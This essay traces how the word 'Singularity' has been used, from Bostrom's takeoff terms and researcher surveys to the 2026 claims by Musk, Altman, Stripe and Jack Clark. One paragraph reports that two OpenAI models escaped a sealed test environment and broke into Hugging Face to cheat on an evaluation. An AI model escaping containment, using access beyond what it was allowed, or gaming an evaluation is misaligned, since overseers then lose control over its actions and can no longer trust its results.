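Hinton's proposal revives an important part of Friendly AI, since Yudkowsky had also wanted a machine that would not need restraining. But its closest precedent is Hibbard's design, which was also modelled on a mother. Hinton did not say how to build maternal instincts into a machine, and Yudkowsky's 2001 warning that such traits do not appear in machines by themselves still applies.

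The proposal also fits "Friendly AI" better than it fits Christiano's "alignment". A good mother often refuses what her child wants, so a machine that cared for people this way would sometimes try to do something other than what its operator wanted. It would refuse to help the poisoner, and it might also stop people from taking risks they had freely chosen, as the robots do in "With Folded Hands".

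## The Singularity from forecast to announcement, 2013 to 2026

### The terms researchers used instead

Yudkowsky's institute gave up the word "Singularity", and Bostrom also avoided it in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide readership. He wrote that people had used it confusedly for many different things and that it had acquired an almost millenarian aura. Most of its meanings had nothing to do with his argument, so he chose narrower terms.

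The term "intelligence explosion" keeps Good's idea of a loop in which machines design better machines, and the expectation that it will run fast. It leaves out Kurzweil's curves and Vinge's prediction horizon.

"Takeoff" means the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, however long it takes. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He expressed its speed as a ratio:

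rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort spent improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a machine does all its own design work, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, I grows exponentially. If recalcitrance is proportional to I, I grows linearly. If recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, I grows at a rate proportional to I², which gives a finite-time singularity. Nobody knows how to measure recalcitrance in advance, so the formula shows what people disagree about but doesn't settle it.

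Christiano proposed a test in 2018 based on economic statistics instead. He called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years, and even a slow takeoff would bring faster growth than any in economic history.

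"Transformative AI", a term in use from about 2016, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition retains the turning point in history that Ulam described but does not require a superhuman mind, since many specialized systems could be transformative together. A superintelligence in a sealed laboratory would not qualify, because it would not change the world.

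### What the surveys asked

Surveys of AI researchers have also asked about the intelligence explosion instead of the Singularity. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. It asked some of them about a version of Good's argument, which holds that once AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. A majority of those asked thought the argument had an "about even chance" or better of being broadly correct.

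An earlier round of the survey, sent in 2016 to authors from two leading conferences, shows how much that majority can depend on the middle answer.

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half leaned against the argument, and 29% leaned towards it. Taking the midpoint of each answer's range gives an average of about 43%.

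The researchers surveyed in 2016 also doubted that an explosion would be very fast. Once machines had overtaken people at every task, their median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at everything within two years, and a 50% chance within thirty. In polls that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013, the chances given for superintelligence were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. All these answers came before the systems that led people to announce the Singularity in 2026. A researcher could reject the intelligence explosion and still expect a Singularity in Vinge's sense, as Walsh did.

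### The word returns

Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* kept both of his dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. In 2005 most researchers had thought 2029 was much too early, but by 2024 the heads of several AI companies expected human-level AI by then or sooner. The subtitle, *When We Merge with AI*, shows that his idea of the Singularity had not changed. By his definition and date, announcements of the Singularity in 2026 were about two decades early.

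Altman revived the word inside the industry. In January 2025 he posted a six-word story, "near the singularity; unclear which side." He said it could be about the simulation hypothesis or about the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of a takeoff happens.

In "The Gentle Singularity", published that June, Altman (2025) took the position that humanity was past the event horizon. As evidence, he wrote that AI was already "smarter than people in many ways" and that some scientists reported being two or three times more productive. He called people's existing use of AI to build better AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code without human help. He predicted systems that could "figure out novel insights" in 2026 and perhaps robots doing tasks in the real world in 2027.

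Altman described what the Singularity would be like without defining it. He wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". People in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and living through the change would probably feel "impressive but manageable". Altman expected people to keep up by getting used to things, which is almost the opposite of the definition in Stiegler's 1989 story, where the effort to keep up overwhelms them.

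Fortune (2025) explained "takeoff" as the moment AI begins to improve itself and put Altman in the slow, or at least "slowish", camp. It reported that some people accused him of hype. In the newsletter Faster, Please!, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and read the title of his essay as persuasion. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that "the default is for everything to be not fine". His objection is about safety and would apply equally to gradual and sudden change.

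### Musk, Hassabis and Altman in 2026

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, announced in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity", and repeated the claim on a podcast with Diamandis, the co-founder of Singularity University. LaPresse (2026) reported that Musk described the Singularity as the irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, and compared it to an event horizon. This description combines two older images awkwardly, because an exponential curve has no point of no return like an event horizon. As evidence that the Singularity had begun, Musk pointed to improvements in algorithms, chips and data.

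At the end of the month, Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity" in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Fortune (2026), the agents exchanged tips on automating Android phones, and one complained about its human. Conversations like these are not evidence of superhuman intelligence or self-improvement. In July Musk gave a better reason, that AI was "already superhuman at many things". That brings him closer to Vinge, but being superhuman at many things, as computers have been at chess since the 1990s, is different from being generally more intelligent than people.

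Musk had money at stake when he made his January remarks, which came as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Electrek (2026) argued that Tesla, with falling sales and earnings, was trying to benefit from enthusiasm about AI, and noted that Musk had predicted human-level AI by 2025 before moving the date to 2026. This record is a good reason not to rely on his word, but it doesn't affect evidence that other people can check.

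Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, was more cautious and said that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes the phrase without defining it, but he seems to have meant a gradual approach with the main event still ahead. Hassabis was then handing over the daily running of the laboratory to concentrate on the future of human-level AI. Axios also reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, preferred "the AI exponential", which describes a curve without implying that any point on it is special.

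Altman told the *Relentless* podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He added that this was part of "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point. He did not define the term, and journalists defined it in different ways. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) defines it as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) defines it as the point where AI surpasses humans. The first definition is Good's loop and the second is Vinge's condition, and either could happen without the other.

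The podcast appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Singularity would involve an AI that not only escaped control but also set its own goals and could sustain itself. The OpenAI models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

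Riemer and Peter objected more generally that current AI cannot make itself smarter. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are fixed by the time people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and a better model requires a new training run that people start. But Good's argument requires only that a machine design a better one, which a model with frozen weights could do without changing itself. The human role in training is the stronger part of the objection. Axios reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers.

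They also denied that there is a single scale of intelligence on which machines could pass people. They wrote that AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. This makes it hard to say when Vinge's condition is met, but it doesn't rule out an explosion in a particular ability, such as AI research. Chalmers's version of the argument allows for such an explosion.

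### Stripe picks a date

In a letter to investors dated 19 August, the online payments company Stripe (2026) wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity", though it conceded that the term was "fuzzy" and "perhaps already overworked". Its reason was "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies. It distinguished this from "millenarian forecasts", the association that had put Bostrom off the word.

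Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported some of the figures behind the claim. Since January, the number of companies incorporating through Stripe's Atlas service had more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year, the largest increase ever. The median business that joined in 2026 was earning 50% more than the median business that joined in 2025 had at the same stage.

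These figures describe Stripe's customers, and the letter acknowledges that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. Using wider data, the Nasdaq Economic Institute found 20% more one-person firms since 2025 but little change in the formation of larger ones. It attributed the difference to AI agents that let one person do the work of several. The change in trend is probably real, but it may consist mostly of people going into business alone. FT Alphaville said AI's effects on national productivity and employment were still barely visible.

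Neither Stripe's definition nor the "quadrillion-dollar world" that Stripe invites investors to imagine in its letter requires a superhuman mind. In that world, which Vinge would have called "a glut of technical riches", the global economy is about ten times the size of today's. At 3% growth a year, it would reach that size in 78 years without any Singularity. The letter points out that if everyone were as productive as the average person in Ireland, the world would be 80% of the way there.

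Stripe's letter says "we decided", which is how people describe a working assumption. Kahn's article changed the wording into a claim about the world, quoting the founders, Patrick and John Collison, as announcing that "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity".

The assumption was convenient for Stripe, which confirmed on the same day that it was buying OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different AI models. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) put the price at more than $8 billion, mostly in stock. The letter also calls private ownership "a growing advantage as we venture into the vicissitudes of the singularity". FT Alphaville noted that the head of a public company might have had to explain what the word meant. TechSpot's *Stripe says the "singularity" began eight months ago* (2026) joked that since nobody was yet worshipping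 machine overlords, Stripe was presumably using another definition.

### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark, a former journalist who co-founded Anthropic, made the most fully argued announcement in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October. He published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined the singularity as a time when AI makes science and technology move "so quickly that it is hard for humans to keep up", and he believed that convincing evidence of it had appeared that year.

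Clark's argument runs as follows:

1. For half a century, countries have employed more and more researchers, but research productivity has fallen.
2. AI can now do part of the work. Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.
3. AI has begun to contribute at the frontier of science. It has supplied core insights for long-standing mathematical problems, designed viruses and drug candidates, and operated laboratory equipment.
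4. Much the same technology is behind all these advances, so science as a whole should speed up.

Economists led by Nicholas Bloom estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. At that rate, research effort has to double about every ten years to keep progress steady. AI would speed up progress only if it made research effort grow faster than that.

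The second step is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten times as much code does not mean ten times as much research. If writing code took 40% of a researcher's time and AI made it ten times as fast, the whole job would take 64% as long as before, so the researcher would work only about 1.6 times as fast.

Clark's strongest evidence comes from mathematics. In October OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems. Kahn reported that mathematicians might need months or years to work through the proofs, which fits Clark's definition almost exactly. But mathematics needs no laboratory, and in sciences that do, experiments take time that faster thinking cannot save. The trial of rentosertib, a lung drug created with generative AI, involves 320 patients over 52 weeks. Clark's evidence therefore supports his claim for mathematics and software, but for most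 other sciences he was making a forecast. In his lecture he describes "the first signs" that AI "may be capable" of frontier science, which is more modest than his conclusion.

Clark cited Vinge's 1993 paper in support, including the sentence that begins "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". Vinge made rapid progress a consequence of greater-than-human intelligence, which he called the essence of the Singularity. Clark's definition requires rapid progress but not greater-than-human intelligence. Rapid progress could occur without such an intelligence, through the work of many machines that are each no better than a good scientist. Clark opened his lecture by saying there was only one of him and that his experience had taken almost 40 years to build. A company, however, can run as many copies of a trained model as it has computers for.

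Clark could have argued that the mathematical results met Vinge's condition anyway, because a system that solves problems that defeated generations of mathematicians is superhuman at solving them. It is less clear whether such a system is more intelligent than people overall, given the uneven abilities that Riemer and Peter described. Clark did not think that AI was already designing its own successors, as Good's loop requires. In an earlier conversation published by Wisdom of Crowds, he expected this to happen perhaps this decade, and named 2028 when pressed. So in his view, the Singularity could begin before full self-improvement did.

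Clark had an interest in persuading policymakers that AI was important, and Anthropic sold shares to the public a month after the lecture. He acknowledged the conflict, writing that he was both "a narrator of what is happening in AI" and one of the people causing it. He told his audience to expect "potentially great peril", though he spent most of the lecture on the benefits.

### Altman moves the date back

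Altman changed his position again in December. He said on a podcast released on the 6th that "we are on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). In less than two years he had said that it was unclear which side of the singularity we were on, that we were past its event horizon, that we were in it, and that we were just before it. AI had not become less capable since July, so he must have been using the word differently, or loosely.

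Elsewhere in the interview, Altman doubted that people could "push the button on full RSI" without anything going wrong (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. His remark suggests that he now thought of the Singularity as beginning when someone starts full RSI, in which case "eve" is the right word for the period before it.

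Altman also said that people can no longer predict as far ahead as they once could. In the Chinese translation carried by 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), he says that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately and that people in 2020 could still roughly predict 2025, but that he now cannot make a confident judgement about 2029. Yet he wrote in his own 2025 essay that anyone who had described the AI of 2025 to people in 2020 would probably have sounded crazy, which contradicts his claim that they could roughly predict 2025. Prediction may well be getting harder, but people also tend to remember the past as more predictable than it was.

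Altman proposed a legal limit on how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Vinge had thought that competition would defeat any such restraint. Altman's answer was to apply the same limits to every laboratory, which would work only if they all complied. He thought the limit could eventually end, because "people will get smarter". He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and presented the proposal as a conclusion he regretted, but it was not purely a sacrifice, because shared limits would hold back OpenAI's rivals as well as OpenAI.

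### Four tests

The table compares these statements on four points: whether machines have surpassed human intellect, whether they improve themselves, whether people can no longer foresee what comes next, and whether there is a break with earlier trends. It leaves out Hassabis's phrase, which is too brief to test.

| Statement | Superhuman intellect | Self-improvement | Unpredictability | Discontinuity |
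|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2024 (for 2045) | Yes, through merging with machines | Yes | Partly | No, a smooth curve |
| Altman, June 2025 | In many ways | Only "larval" | For discoveries, less so for daily life | No, "one smooth curve" |
| Musk, 2026 | At many things | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, a point of no return |
| Altman, July 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No, a single exponential |
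| Stripe, August 2026 | Not claimed | Not claimed | Partly, the world is harder to predict | Yes, an inflection in trends |
| Clark, October 2026 | In some frontier work | In part | Partly, change will be disorienting | Yes, science speeds up |
| Altman, December 2026 | Still to come | Not yet in full | Yes, even for 2029 | Still to come |

Nobody in the table claimed all four conditions already held. Stripe's statement would be true even if AI never surpassed people at anything, and in his December statement Altman put the main event in the future. Musk and Altman both said the world was in the Singularity, but Musk meant a point of no return, while Altman denied there was any decisive point.

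The evidence for the four conditions is also mixed. AI has surpassed people in parts of mathematics and some other fields. It does much of the work of improving AI, but people are still in charge. Prediction seems to be getting harder, though nobody has measured this well. Software and mathematics have changed abruptly, but the economy as a whole has not.

### Without the word

Chalmers's test was to ban the disputed word and see what people still disagree about. In Stripe's case, almost no disagreement is left. Riemer and Peter could accept that people started many more companies in 2026 without changing their minds about whether AI can improve itself.

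Clark and Vinge also differ mostly in how they use the word "Singularity". It can be true both that AI has begun to speed up science and that no machine yet surpasses people in general. But the choice of words still affects how an audience reacts. Economists who hear that the Singularity has begun may expect machines beyond human control, although Clark's main claim was that science will move faster.

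The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that none of the chief executives making these claims "has actually defined what they mean". This criticism is fair of Altman, but Musk and Stripe each gave at least a rough definition. Marcus himself tested the claims against several meanings at once, arguing that the promised age of abundance had not arrived, that companies were quietly rehiring people after boasting that AI had replaced them, and that people could still switch the machines off. The first two points count against Musk's promises but not against Clark's claim about science. The third is about control, and Clark did not say people had lost it.

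Without the word "Singularity", some disagreement would remain, mostly about the future. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he expected superintelligence by 2030. He did not think it had arrived, and had argued for a year and a half that current models were less productive because they lacked basic learning abilities. Marcus did not expect a Singularity this decade. The two would still disagree about how soon machines will be able to do AI research without people.

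Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thought the start of the Singularity might look like a single week in November. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists that week's results. An Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Anthropic and OpenAI published rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about the limits of computation, five hours apart. A historian used an OpenAI model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes.

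These results are stronger evidence than anything Altman or Musk cited, because experts had failed for decades to settle the mathematical questions. They are evidence that AI can now go beyond the best human work in mathematics, but they do not show that it can improve itself without people. They therefore support Vinge's condition, within mathematics, better than they support Good's loop.

Marcus also doubted that there would be a "single magic moment that our descendants think of as the singularity". Altman had made a similar point in July, when he announced that the singularity had arrived.
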